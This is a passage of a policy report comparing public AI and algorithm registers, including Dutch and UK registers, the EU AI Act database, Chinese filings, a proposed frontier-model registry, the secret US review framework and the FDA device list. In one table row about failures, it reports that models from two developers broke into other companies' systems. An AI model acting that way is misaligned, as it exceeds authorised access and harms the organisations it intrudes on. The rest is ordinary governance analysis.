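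The researchers translated Lorenz's design into English and turned each requirement into an item that an auditor could look for. They then searched both platforms with no more access than any visitor has and gave every item one of four marks:

- **Yes:** the visitor can find all the required information, such as a system's name and purpose.
- **No:** the information is missing, although the public could reasonably expect to see it. PLS, for example, has no fields for data-protection impact assessments.
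- **Partially:** the platform has made a start. MaKI has fields for those assessments, but they were empty for every system the researchers analysed.
- **No access:** an outsider can't tell, for instance because the information concerns how the platform encrypts its data. This mark doesn't mean that the platform falls short.

Finally, they grouped the marks under Lorenz's goals, drew a pie chart for each goal and listed the changes each platform would need.

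Both platforms disclosed basic facts about systems reasonably well, but were much worse at disclosing risk. PLS published no risk classifications. MaKI gave some systems a risk class, but did not explain how it was assigned or what the agency would do if something went wrong. In general, neither platform disclosed training data or how developers had validated a system, and neither let readers comment on a particular entry. The quality of the information was also doubtful, since MaKI's list of AI methods mixed techniques with fields of application and the PLS entry form accepted any text.

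The marks need careful interpretation. Neither platform shows a data-protection assessment, yet MaKI gets a "partially" and PLS a "no". The pie charts also give every item the same weight, as Peljto and colleagues acknowledge, so a missing logo counts as much as missing results from a fundamental-rights assessment. PLS exists mainly to promote research and innovation, so it is unsurprising that it makes a poor government register.

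The audit checked only whether information was present, so an agency could have scored well by filling every field with false statements. To verify the information, the researchers would have needed access to the systems or the agencies' records.

### Which algorithms are missing

The most serious criticism of registers is that governments list their harmless systems and leave out the dangerous ones. Cath and Jansen made this criticism in 2021, when neither the Amsterdam nor the Helsinki register included anything on welfare or law enforcement. That same year, the Dutch government fell over a scandal in which the tax office, relying on automated systems, wrongly accused thousands of families of benefit fraud. A Dutch court had also ruled against a welfare fraud detection system that the government had disclosed very little about. Cath and Jansen doubted that a voluntary register would have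 listed such a system.

Even the entries in Amsterdam's register gave an incomplete picture of algorithm use in the city. One described the city's own cars that scan number plates for parking control, but not the scanning vehicles run by commercial operators. Another covered cameras that monitored whether people kept 1.5 metres apart during the pandemic, without mentioning that the police were trying out facial recognition in the same places. During 2021 the city removed that entry and one other from the register's homepage, and Cath and Jansen could not find out why.

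They call the result "ethics theater", by analogy with security measures that make people feel safe without making them much safer. Their more basic objection is that the agency has usually decided to use a system by the time it appears in a register, so the public never gets to discuss whether the agency should use AI for the job at all.

The charge was already a little too strong in 2021. One of Amsterdam's three entries described an algorithm that estimated how likely someone was to be illegally letting a home to tourists, which could harm a person it wrongly flagged. The charge fits the Dutch national register even less well. By June 2026, agencies had classed 41 of its descriptions as high-risk AI systems and 653 as impactful algorithms. Scassa found 13 entries on policing, including facial recognition and predictive policing. The register also includes Rotterdam's welfare model, although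 that entry lacks the most important facts. The British repository, *Find out how algorithmic tools are used in public organisations*, includes a tool that summarises barring referrals, which can lead to a ban on working with children or vulnerable adults.

The criticism still seems fair in Germany, where Peljto and colleagues found no systems from the Federal Criminal Police or the Federal Police on either platform, despite credible reports that German police forces use AI.

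Many Dutch systems are missing as well. In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit reported that 70 central government organisations had told it about 433 AI systems, but only 5% (about 22) were in the register. DataGuidance's *Netherlands* (2024), a summary of the report, adds that 167 of the systems were still experiments and that agencies did not have to register them all.

Local government was slow to register algorithms too. *Algorithm Registers* (Nieuwenhuizen, 2024), as reported by Peljto and colleagues, found that more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing. In July 2025 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, reported the same in *Algoritmeregistratie in Nederland moet beter*. By June 2026 about 195 of the 342 municipalities had published something. Amsterdam had 69 descriptions, while Breda, also among the largest cities, had two.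 Eleven of the twelve provinces had published, but only two of the 25 regional health services had.

A municipality with no entries may have no algorithms, and the register lets organisations explain why they publish nothing. Officials may also not know which algorithms they have. For *Lots of room for improvement surrounding the algorithm use in city counsels* (2025), the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sent freedom of information requests to the ten largest municipalities. Only Nijmegen answered within the legal limit of four weeks, and the municipalities' own algorithm inventories were of poor quality. A register compiled from such inventories will have the same gaps.

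A register's definition of AI can also exclude systems. European Commission guidelines list linear and logistic regression as examples of methods outside the AI Act's definition. Lorenz's design uses that definition, so a German register built to it could omit a simple statistical formula that scores benefit claimants, however much harm the formula does. The Dutch and British registers cover algorithms more generally.

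### Who benefits from the entries

Haataja and colleagues, who defend registers, wrote in 2020 that a register is only a foundation for tackling harmful algorithms and biased data, not a solution in itself. The philosopher Luciano Floridi, whose praise for the first registers provoked Cath and Jansen's paper, argued that the mere fact that "someone may be watching" improves what governments do with AI. Cath and Jansen reply that watching is often not enough to hold powerful institutions to account, and that the work falls to a few overburdened experts, campaigners and journalists.

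British research on public attitudes supports a more modest defence of registers. According to the Open Government Partnership, an international body, people may not look up records themselves, but they liked that the information was available and thought specialists should be able to examine it on their behalf.

This defence works only if specialists can use the entries, and Nieuwenhuizen's study suggests they often can't. Dutch oversight authorities and civil society watchdogs told her the information was of limited use. Only 5% of entries included a fundamental-rights assessment, the document a watchdog would probably want first.

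Some agencies deliberately withhold details. The ACM, the Dutch competition and consumer regulator, describes some of its algorithms only in broad terms because it fears that full details would undermine its supervision, according to NL Digital Government. A company that knew what triggers an investigation could avoid the trigger. That is a reasonable concern about disclosing how a detection method works, but a weaker reason to withhold its error rate, which would not tell anyone how to escape detection.

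Nieuwenhuizen also found that filling in the form made civil servants think about whether the system was justified, what its legal basis was and how they managed its risks. She calls registration a "meaningful box-ticking exercise". Peljto and colleagues cite similar findings from van Vliet and colleagues' six case studies of Dutch public organisations. Registers have this benefit even if nobody reads the entries, though it is probably smaller when an official starts from a description that the supplier has already written.

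### Proposals for better registers

The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens and Bits of Freedom both want the Netherlands to make registration compulsory. This would probably produce more entries, as it seems to have done in Britain, where agencies published six records in the two and a half years to May 2024 and 53 in the following year. But the Dutch register is larger and grew without any such duty. Compulsory registration would also do little to help an assessor if agencies submitted entries like the address card.

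Soizic Pénicaud and the group IA Ciudadana, who surveyed 34 registers in the EU, therefore recommend that agencies give a reason whenever they withhold information instead of leaving the field empty. Under that rule, the agency behind the address algorithm would have to say whether it had done an impact assessment.

Experts disagree about when an agency should register a system. Lorenz would include only systems that are or have been in use, so that plans and prototypes don't crowd out the systems that affect people now. Pénicaud and IA Ciudadana want agencies to register systems before using them, while citizens can still influence the decision. Earlier registration would partly answer Cath and Jansen's objection that the public hears too late. A register can serve both aims if readers can filter entries by status, and the Eurocities standard already has seven stages, from planned to retired.

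Lorenz also proposes that registers record the date of every change and keep the earlier versions. If the Dutch register had linked each version of Rotterdam's entry to a version of the model, the reporters could have checked whether the city's statement about age was false for the model they examined.

Peljto and colleagues suggest letting agencies attach technical documents about performance and training data to an entry. A model card summarises how developers tested a model and where it works badly, and a datasheet describes where a dataset came from and what it contains. The Dutch standard, the Eurocities standard and Lorenz's design all lack a field for these documents. Ordinary readers could keep the short description, while specialists would have figures to examine. The agency or its supplier would still write the documents, so an outsider who doubted a figure would need access to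 the system to check it.

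## The EU database of high-risk AI systems

City and national registers list only systems that governments use, and most depend on agencies to volunteer the information. The EU's AI Act requires private companies as well as public bodies to enter certain systems in a central database, most of which the public will be able to search. The database was still not running in December 2026, and earlier that year the EU changed the timetable and shortened some of the entries. However, the law specifies the fields, which show what an outsider will be able to learn.

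### Who has to register

The Act has its most detailed requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. A system can be high-risk because of what people use it for. Annex III lists eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services and benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. A system can also be high-risk because it is part of a product that EU safety law already regulates, such as a medical device. Only systems in the Annex III areas need to be registered, according to the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The general-purpose models behind chatbots have separate disclosure duties.

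Article 71 tells the Commission to set up the database, and Article 49 lays down who must register. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows three duties:

- A provider of a high-risk system registers itself and the system before putting it on the market or into service.
- A provider that has concluded that its system is not high-risk, although the system belongs to an Annex III area, registers it too.
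- A public authority or EU institution, or anyone acting on its behalf, registers its use of a high-risk system before that use begins.

The supplier of the hypothetical fraud tool would therefore register the tool, and the city would register its own use and link to the supplier's entry. This partly answers Cath and Jansen's complaint that the public hears of a system too late to discuss it. But Article 49 sets no minimum interval between registration and use, so the city could start scoring claims the day after it registers.

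### What the public will be able to read

Annex VIII lists the fields for each kind of entry. In plain words, they are:

| Who writes the entry | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Provider of a high-risk system | Contact details; the system's trade name and any other reference that identifies it; its purpose and the functions it supports; a "basic and concise" description of the data it uses and how it works; whether it is on the market, in service, withdrawn or recalled; the EU countries where it is available; details and a scan of any certificate from an outside body; the provider's declaration that it meets the Act's requirements; instructions for use; an optional web link |
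| Provider that considers its system not high-risk | Contact details; the system's name and purpose; the exemption the provider relies on; whether the system is on the market, in service, withdrawn or recalled |
| Public body that uses a high-risk system | Contact details; a link to the provider's entry; a summary of the findings of its fundamental-rights impact assessment; a summary of its data-protection impact assessment, where the law requires one |

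The most informative item is probably the instructions for use. Annex VIII has no field for performance, but Article 13 of the Act requires the instructions to state the system's accuracy and the metric used, and to describe known circumstances that could make the system dangerous. They must also cover performance for particular groups and the data used for training and testing, but only "where appropriate", which leaves providers some room to say little about groups. If providers upload proper instructions, outsiders will learn more about performance than they can from the Dutch register.

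Authorities can see much more than the public. Every provider of a high-risk system must keep technical documentation that lets authorities assess whether the system complies, but the public has no right to see it. Under Annex IV, this file includes the system's version, the origin of its training data, its test reports and its accuracy for the groups of people it is meant to be used on. National authorities can ask for the file, as can notified bodies, which are outside organisations authorised to check products. A public body that protects fundamental rights can get it through the national supervisor if it needs the file for its work.

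A notified body can also get full access to the training and test data, which Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access, and run its own tests if the provider's don't satisfy it. It gets access to the trained model and its parameters, or white-box access, only when all other reasonable means have failed. Few Annex III systems will go through such a check, because the European Commission asks for a notified body's certificate only for biometric systems. Most entries will therefore rely on the provider's own declaration.

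The six questions give the following results for a system in the public part of the database.

| Question | What the public can read | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1. System, version, place | The trade name, any other identifying reference and the countries where the system is available. Public bodies also name themselves as users. | A required version number, the offices that use the system, and most private users |
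| 2. Purpose and people | The intended purpose and, for public bodies' uses, summaries of impact assessments | How many people the system affects |
| 3. Data | A short description of the data the system takes in and how it works | The origin of the training data, unless the instructions explain it |
| 4. Performance | The accuracy figures in the instructions | The test reports and the results from actual use |
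| 5. Failures | Whether the provider has recalled the system, and the known risks in the instructions | The reasons for a recall, complaints, and the serious incidents that providers report to authorities |
| 6. Outside checks | The provider's declaration, contact details and, for some systems, a certificate | The evidence behind the declaration, and any way to test the system |

The supplier in the invented example knew that its fraud tool wrongly flagged single parents more often than other people. Annex VIII has no field for this information. A claimant's lawyer would find it in the database only if the supplier had put results by group in the instructions, or if the city had discovered the problem and mentioned it in the summary of its impact assessment.

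### Police, borders and infrastructure

Systems for law enforcement, migration, asylum and border control go into a section of the database that only the Commission and certain national authorities can open. This includes biometric systems, such as facial recognition for the police. The database will therefore not fill the gap that Peljto and colleagues found in public information about German police systems.

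The closed section also contains less information than the public one. For a high-risk police system, the provider gives its contact details, the system's name, purpose and status, and the countries where it is available. The provider leaves out the certificate, the declaration, the instructions for use, and the description of the data and how the system works. The police force that uses the system doesn't have to submit a summary of either impact assessment.

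Some of this information could help suspects evade detection, which is a good reason to hide it from the public. That risk is a weaker reason to leave it out of a section that only supervisors can read, although hackers would have a strong motive to attack a central store of police methods. Supervisors can still demand the full technical documentation, but they can learn little from the entry about which systems to examine first.

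Providers of high-risk systems that help to run critical infrastructure (road traffic, digital infrastructure or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity) register them at national level rather than in the EU database. Article 49 does not specify what the national entries must contain or whether the public can read them, so both may vary by country. Public authorities that use these systems don't have to register that use in the EU database either.

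### Private users

A bank that scores loan applicants or a company that screens CVs does not have to register its use of a high-risk system unless it acts on behalf of a public body. Recital 131 of the Act, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, says it may register voluntarily. AlgorithmWatch, the campaign group that published Lorenz's register design, objects that the database therefore does not show where systems are used.

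If 300 companies buy the same CV-screening tool, the database will contain one entry for it, from the provider, with a list of countries. If someone finds a serious fault in the tool, a journalist won't be able to look up which employers use it, and nobody will be able to estimate how many applicants it has affected. A rejected applicant is slightly better off, because the Act separately requires deployers to tell people when they use a high-risk system to make or help make decisions about them.

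Requiring every private user to register would produce a great many entries, often from small firms that know little about the software they bought. But each entry could be limited to contact details and a link, which is what a public body's entry contains apart from its two summaries. That would be enough to answer AlgorithmWatch's objection. The European Commission's *Welcome to the High-Risk AI Systems Database* overstates the database's current coverage when it offers "a comprehensive view of AI systems deployed across the EU".

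### The dispute over exempted systems

Not every system in an Annex III area is high-risk. Travers Smith's *EU agrees to delay key AI Act compliance deadlines* explains that, under Article 6(3), a provider can conclude that its own system poses no significant risk, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task or refines the results of work a person has already completed. The provider is then exempt from the requirements for high-risk systems but must still register under Article 49(2).

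Nobody has to approve the provider's conclusion in advance, and it may be wrong. For example, a company might sell software that files job applications by vacancy and describe this as a narrow procedural task. If the software also puts the most promising applications at the top of each file, it influences who gets an interview, and the exemption is doubtful. A public entry would at least let a trade union or a competitor notice the claim and complain to the authorities.

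On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to delete this duty in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. One aim of the package was to reduce the registration burden on providers of such systems, according to a summary from IPEX, a platform EU parliaments use to exchange information. It is reasonable to ask why the provider of a system that poses no significant risk should have to fill in a form for a database of high-risk systems. Under the proposal, the provider would still have had to document its reasoning and show it to the authorities on request.

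IAPP's *A view from Brussels* reported that industry largely welcomed the idea, while civil society groups and some legislators warned that it could create an enforcement loophole. The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor also objected. The critics had the better argument, because the Commission's case assumed that providers classify their systems correctly, which is what an authority needs to check. An authority can't ask for the reasoning behind a classification if it doesn't know the system exists. A provider that wrongly claimed the exemption would have avoided both the high-risk rules and a public record of its claim.

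According to the law firm A&O Shearman, the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, both restored the duty in their versions of the text. *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal*, in The Brussels Times, reported that negotiators reached a provisional deal on 7 May 2026 under which providers would again have to register exempted systems. Parliament adopted the agreed text on 16 June, by 423 votes to 57 according to the legislation tracker Digital Policy Alert. The Council approved it on 29 June, and it became Regulation (EU) 2026/1744.

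The final text, on the EU's legal website EUR-Lex, does not amend Article 49 at all, so the duty to register survived in full. The Regulation did remove two of the nine fields for exempted systems. Providers no longer have to summarise why they consider the system not high-risk, or list the countries where it is available. They still have to give:

- their own contact details, and those of any representative or person who submits the entry for them;
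- the system's name and purpose;
- the condition in Article 6(3) that they rely on;
- whether the system is on the market, in service, withdrawn or recalled.

According to the official justification in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, registration remains crucial for "effective market surveillance and public accountability", but the requirements should be simpler and more proportionate.

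The two deletions save very little work for providers, who must write a full assessment anyway and could have summarised it in a few sentences. Outsiders lose more, because the entry for the invented filing software would show that the company relies on the exemption for narrow procedural tasks, but not why it thinks ranking applications counts as such a task. A Portuguese official also couldn't tell from the entry whether anyone sells the software in Portugal.

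Exempted police and border systems get even less scrutiny. Their entries in the closed section omit the condition the provider relies on to claim the exemption, so a supervisor sees only what the system is for and who made it. Article 49 still refers to the country field for these entries, apparently through a drafting mistake, although the Regulation has deleted that field.

### When registration starts

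The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems (those in the Annex III areas) were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Regulation 2026/1744 postponed them to 2 December 2027, and postponed the rules for high-risk systems embedded in products to 2 August 2028. The EU said the main reasons were delays in the technical standards that providers need and in the national arrangements for supervising and assessing systems. The rules that apply from 2028 will add few entries to the database, because a system embedded in a product has to be registered only if it also belongs to an Annex III area.

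The start date of the duty to register is less clear. The Regulation postponed the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, which cover classification, technical requirements and the obligations of providers and deployers. Article 49 is in the fifth section, so it formally began to apply to Annex III systems on 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including business registration requirement for Annex III high-risk AI systems*. Henning (2026), in *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards*, an extract from a report for the news site Euractiv, pointed out that companies might still have had to register by that date.

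A good argument against that reading is that the rules that decide which systems are high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so it is doubtful that Article 49 covers any system before then. A provider that registered now would also have to upload a declaration that its system meets requirements that are not yet in force. The final text doesn't settle the matter, but providers can't comply yet anyway, because they have nowhere to register. Henning reported that the Commission had pushed the database back to the second half of 2027. *The View from Brussels # 27-2026* (2026), published by the German internet industry association eco, cites Euractiv and puts the launch in the third quarter.

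The database is so far a trial website, marked "POC" for proof of concept. Its entries are evidently test data and provide no evidence about real systems. In August 2026 the site's search page, the European Commission's *High-risk AI systems*, showed 23 systems. One is called "Break Down System", and its entry lists "ABC" as the information it uses. Another manages a power grid, although under the Commission's guidance such systems belong in national databases. The European Commission's *Deployments* listed 22 uses, including a product for education and training registered to the police in The Hague and a tool called AI_BIAS whose user is named "six-seven".

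The real database may also fill slowly, because the Act exempts many older systems. If a company's hiring tool is on the market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply to it only if its design changes significantly after that date, so it may never appear. Providers and users of older systems intended for public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to comply, so a benefit fraud tool that a city bought in 2024 might not appear until then.

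## Disclosure to governments and not to the public

The EU database lists police systems in a section closed to the public, and even supervisors learn little from those entries. Officials elsewhere get much more information. Chinese providers send assessments of their own algorithms to the government, and US officials have tested models before release. A 2024 proposal would have developers report the size, security and test results of their most powerful models. Outsiders see only a small part of this information, and they can't read the US rules either.

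### Algorithm and AI filings in China

In March 2022 China began requiring providers to file recommendation algorithms, such as those behind news feeds, short videos and search results. In January 2023 it extended the duty to services that generate text, voices, images or virtual people. The duty applies only to services with "public opinion attributes" or the capacity to mobilise society, according to *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (解, 任 and 周, 2026), an overview from the law firm Han Kun. Roughly, these are services that could influence what large numbers of people think or do.

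According to *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), a provider submits its name, the algorithm's field of application and a self-assessment report within ten days of launch. The paper says the register exists mainly to manage generative AI's effect on public opinion and to prevent social disruption. Officials may therefore learn a lot from the self-assessment about politically sensitive output and little about ordinary quality. For example, the provider of a health chatbot could describe in detail how it blocks banned topics without saying how often the chatbot recommends the wrong dose.

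*Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* found that filing can also serve as a kind of approval, so officials may be able to ask for more than the form requires.

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, publishes notices naming the generative AI services that have completed a national filing. Local regulators separately register apps that run on a model someone else has filed. By the end of 2025 there were 748 services and 435 apps, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration issued filing information for generative AI services* (2026) adds 48 services and 46 apps for January and February 2026. A notice of 13 May, also logged by Digital Policy Alert, added 72 services and 49 apps for March and April, bringing the totals to 868 services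 and 530 apps. About 37 services a month completed a filing in 2025, and 30 a month did in the first four months of 2026.

Such counts are more useful for following the industry than for assessing a product, and they are sometimes inconsistent. Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026) reports that the city has 30% of China's filed models, 147 registered apps, and 35% of models and apps combined. But 147 is only 34% of the national total for apps, and the combined share can't be higher than both the model share and the app share. The city may have used an older national total.

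| Question | What officials have | What an outside assessor has |
|---|---|---|
| 1. System, version, place | The provider and the service | The names of filed services and registered apps |
| 2. Purpose and people | The field of application | Whatever the provider says publicly |
| 3. Data | Anything the self-assessment says about it | For recommendation services, the basic logic, which providers must explain to users |
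| 4. Performance | The provider's self-assessment and, for some services, a security assessment | No test results |
| 5. Failures | Problems the provider chooses to report | Nothing from the register |
| 6. Outside checks | A chance to question the provider about the filing | Black-box tests, once the service is open to the public |

### A proposed registry for the most powerful models

McKernon and colleagues wanted national governments to keep a registry of the most powerful AI models, and developers to register each model before the public could use it. They gave the registry four purposes: to show officials what the models can do, to identify the models that a rule applies to, to help governments write better rules, and to build technical expertise in the civil service.

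The form would ask only for information that serves one of these purposes. Registration would not involve a licence or a safety standard, because McKernon and colleagues considered the methods for testing models too immature for that. A model would qualify if it met any one of four conditions:

- at least 10^26 operations of computation in training;
- at least 10^14 tokens of training data (a token is a small unit of data, such as a word or part of one);
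- at least 10^12 parameters (weights) active while it runs;
- at least 10^23 operations, if the developer trained it mainly on data about a high-risk subject such as biological weapons or cyberattacks, or if it has shown that it makes such work easier.

They chose these numbers to leave out every model released before 2024. The invented city's fraud tool would be far too small to qualify, as would most systems in the Dutch register.

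Developers would report the number of parameters and the amount of training computation to within 10%, and the amount of training data to within 5%. They would tick boxes for the types of data, outline the architecture and state whether the weights, data and code are open. They would also describe the model's functions, its security, the results of their own evaluations and how they monitor it after release.

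Developers would confirm or update each entry twice a year. A new version in an existing family would need a full entry only if it exceeded the family's most capable member by, say, 20% in size, data or computation. This saves paperwork, but McKernon and colleagues acknowledge that a little extra training can change a model's behaviour greatly, so an official could have an accurate entry for the family and still know little about the version people are using.

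Asking for the minimum leaves other gaps. A developer would have to report the results of its evaluations but would not have to run any particular one. If it never tested a model for bias, it would have no bias results to report, and if it did test and found something embarrassing, it might regret running the test.

| Question | What officials would have | What an outside assessor would have |
|---|---|---|
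| 1. System, version, place | The name, status and release date of each version, but no required list of users | A searchable list of registered models, each with an identifier |
| 2. Purpose and people | A few sentences on the main uses | Any documentation the developer has published |
| 3. Data | The amount and types, but not the sources | Nothing from the registry |
| 4. Performance | Results of the tests the developer chose to run | Nothing from the registry |
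| 5. Failures | What the developer monitors and when it would respond, but not necessarily a list of incidents | Nothing from the registry |
| 6. Outside checks | Someone to contact, but no right to test the model | Confirmation that the developer registered the model |

The public list is for enforcement. Businesses would have to check that any qualifying model they used was registered, and developers could display a logo to show that their models were registered. Customers could easily mistake the logo for a safety mark, although it would show only that the developer had filled in the registration form.

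The United States had the beginnings of such a registry when McKernon and colleagues wrote. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI required developers to tell the government about any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. If the model also had dangerous capabilities, they had to report their security measures and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, according to NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*. Some US states now require confidential risk summaries, but the federal government has turned to voluntary testing.

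### The unpublished US review framework

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026), published in the Federal Register. It gave officials 60 days to create a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities and a voluntary framework for reviewing the most capable models. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model is covered, and then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners", organisations that the developer and the government choose together to get the model early. The order says it does not authorise compulsory licensing.

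Anthropic and OpenAI have voluntarily let a Commerce Department centre test their models before release since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, a think tank. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the government also worked with OpenAI before the company released GPT-5.6 in July 2026. A month earlier, the government had used export controls to take Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models effectively off the market. It then worked with Anthropic on the models' security before they became available again.

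Officials met the 1 August deadline for the new framework. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Semafor reported that on 4 August officials went through the framework with invited companies and told them it would stay private.

Most of what the public knows about its contents comes from people who attended those meetings or heard about them. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either, and that it excludes open models. During the review, the model stays in a secure environment where only certain employees can use it and a log records who does. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the public release, which makes it more likely that the tests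 apply to the model people will use.

Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the framework in August under the Freedom of Information Act and sued on 1 September (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). Just over a week later, more than two dozen organisations, including the conservative Americans for Prosperity and the consumer group Public Citizen, asked the White House to publish it (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*).

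The government has disclosed very little since. In September it gave Protect Democracy 132 almost entirely redacted pages, according to Marcus (2026), *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. On 30 October it withheld everything it had found in response to a narrower request, despite what The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* describes as a September agreement.

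The government had to list the 30 records it was withholding, and Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the list. The framework is a seven-page document dated 31 July. Another 28 records are messages telling AI companies which trusted partners could have early access to a covered model. The earliest message is dated 25 June, so the government was approving partners five weeks before it had a final framework. The government cites a draft executive order from May as the record of its legal authority. Its grounds for withholding the records include national security, commercial confidentiality and legal privilege. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on these grounds by 6 November.

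| Question | What officials have | What an outside assessor has |
|---|---|---|
| 1. System, version, place | A near-final version of the model | No list of covered models, though some companies say theirs have been reviewed |
| 2. Purpose and people | The names of the trusted partners | No names |
| 3. Data | Access to the model; the order does not mention training data | Nothing from the review |
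| 4. Performance | Results on the classified cyber test | Neither the test nor the results |
| 5. Failures | Whatever the review uncovers | What companies admit, as OpenAI and Anthropic did when their models broke into other companies' systems |
| 6. Outside checks | Their own tests, for up to 30 days | Tests of the released model, but no way to repeat the government's |

Disclosure to officials is also incomplete, because the order provides only for a test of cyber capabilities. A hospital choosing a model for patient letters would need different evidence even if the government published every result.

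### Arguments for and against confidential filing

Companies are wary of auditors because they worry about attackers, competitors and lawsuits, and the same worries give them reasons to tell officials more than they tell the public. McKernon and colleagues add that the locations of data centres could help saboteurs. But confidentiality doesn't guarantee that companies will disclose everything to a government. McKernon and colleagues' proposed registry would have kept most entries confidential, and they still left out the sources of training data because they expected developers to resist. Governments can also fail to protect the information they collect, as in the 2015 breach at the US Office of Personnel Management, which affected 22.1 million records.

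Confidential filing is probably also faster, because a developer can hand over draft results without preparing a public version. That matters when a review lasts 30 days at most. Speed is a reason to keep filings private, but it doesn't explain why officials can't publish seven pages of rules.

The main problem with secrecy is that nobody can check the regulator's work. Aya Ibrahim, quoted in AI Now Institute's *The new secret White House AI rulebook*, objects that the public can't judge the quality or relevance of the government's benchmarks. If the classified test missed a common kind of attack, a model could pass and its developer would have no reason to complain. Secrecy makes it harder for developers to train on the questions, which Bucknall and colleagues worried about with tests run on a company's own servers. But hiding the questions would be enough for that, and the White House has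 also hidden the terms of the review.

Companies that haven't seen the terms can't easily decide whether to take part, and Semafor reported industry concern that some will stay out for that reason. Evaluators abroad have a similar problem, because it is unclear whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions*).

Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, argues that the secrecy favours the big companies that have read the rules. The coalition's letter also warns that it could entrench the most powerful developers while leaving open-source companies uninformed. The framework reportedly does not apply to open-source models, so the secrecy matters less to their developers than to a company whose closed model is close to the unknown threshold. It may also matter to the customers of smaller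 developers. The government says it drew the trusted partners from confidential customer lists, so a bank that buys its AI from a smaller developer may never be considered for early access.

Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only", and the export controls on Anthropic's models support that view. A company that has seen the government take a rival's products off the market may not feel free to refuse a review. This weakens the argument that the scheme doesn't need public rules because it is voluntary.

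Regulators in other industries publish part of the information they hold. The US Food and Drug Administration tells the public which drugs it has approved but keeps trade secrets confidential, and the EU publishes the hazard classification of chemicals but not their full composition. The White House could similarly publish the terms of the review and the names of the models it has examined while keeping the test questions secret. An assessor could then find out whether the government had tested a model, though not how it had performed.

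## Lists of authorised medical AI devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) publishes a list of the AI-enabled medical devices it has authorised for sale, with links to summaries of the evidence. Critics want the White House to do roughly the same for powerful AI models. A hospital can check whether the FDA has reviewed a product and read some information about the tests, but it learns less about how the product will work on its own patients. Many predictive tools in hospital software never go through the FDA.

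### What the list contains

The FDA's list of AI medical devices had 1,614 entries after its update of 4 September 2026, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). At the end of August 2024 it had 903. Of those, 692 were for radiology, 91 for cardiology and 29 for neurology, according to RAPS (2025), a society for regulatory professionals. Radiology still accounts for about three-quarters of the list.

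The FDA lists each device's submission number, name and company. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, a study of all 903 devices, also collected the country of origin, medical specialty and type of application from the FDA's website and the attached summaries.

The FDA warns that its list is not exhaustive. It compiles the list from its own public summaries, AI-specific product codes and manufacturers' materials, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA updates its list of AI, machine learning-enabled medical devices*. A device could be missing if none of these sources mentions AI. A hospital therefore can't conclude from a missing entry that a scanner contains no AI or that the FDA never authorised it.

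In July 2025 the FDA said it would explore ways to tag devices that contain foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots, according to AuntMinnie's *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update*. Buyers would want to know this because software that writes free text can go wrong in more ways than software that draws a box around a lump. In August 2026 the agency asked for views on how to evaluate generative AI devices before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026).

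Of the 903 devices, 877 (97%) reached the market through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Another 22 used the De Novo route, for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk. The other four went through premarket approval, the most demanding route. The FDA says all listed devices have had "a focused review" of their overall safety and effectiveness. But a manufacturer can show substantial equivalence without showing that patients do better with the new device. The manufacturer also normally writes the public 510(k) summary.

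### How much manufacturers disclose

*Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* separately recorded two kinds of result that a summary may contain. Statistical results include sensitivity (the share of ill patients the device flags) and specificity (the share of healthy patients it does not flag). Clinical results include survival, time to treatment and cost. A device can have excellent sensitivity and still make no difference to survival, for instance if it finds only what a radiologist would have noticed just as soon.

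Evidence on patients is rare. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for it across every AI device the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025:

| Evidence found | Devices, out of 1,357 |
|---|---|
| Link to a registered prospective trial, which follows patients forward in time | 34 (2.5%) |
| Posted trial results | 12 (0.9%) |
| Peer-reviewed publication | 12 (0.9%) |
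| Study of patient outcomes such as death, illness or readmission | 3 (0.2%) |

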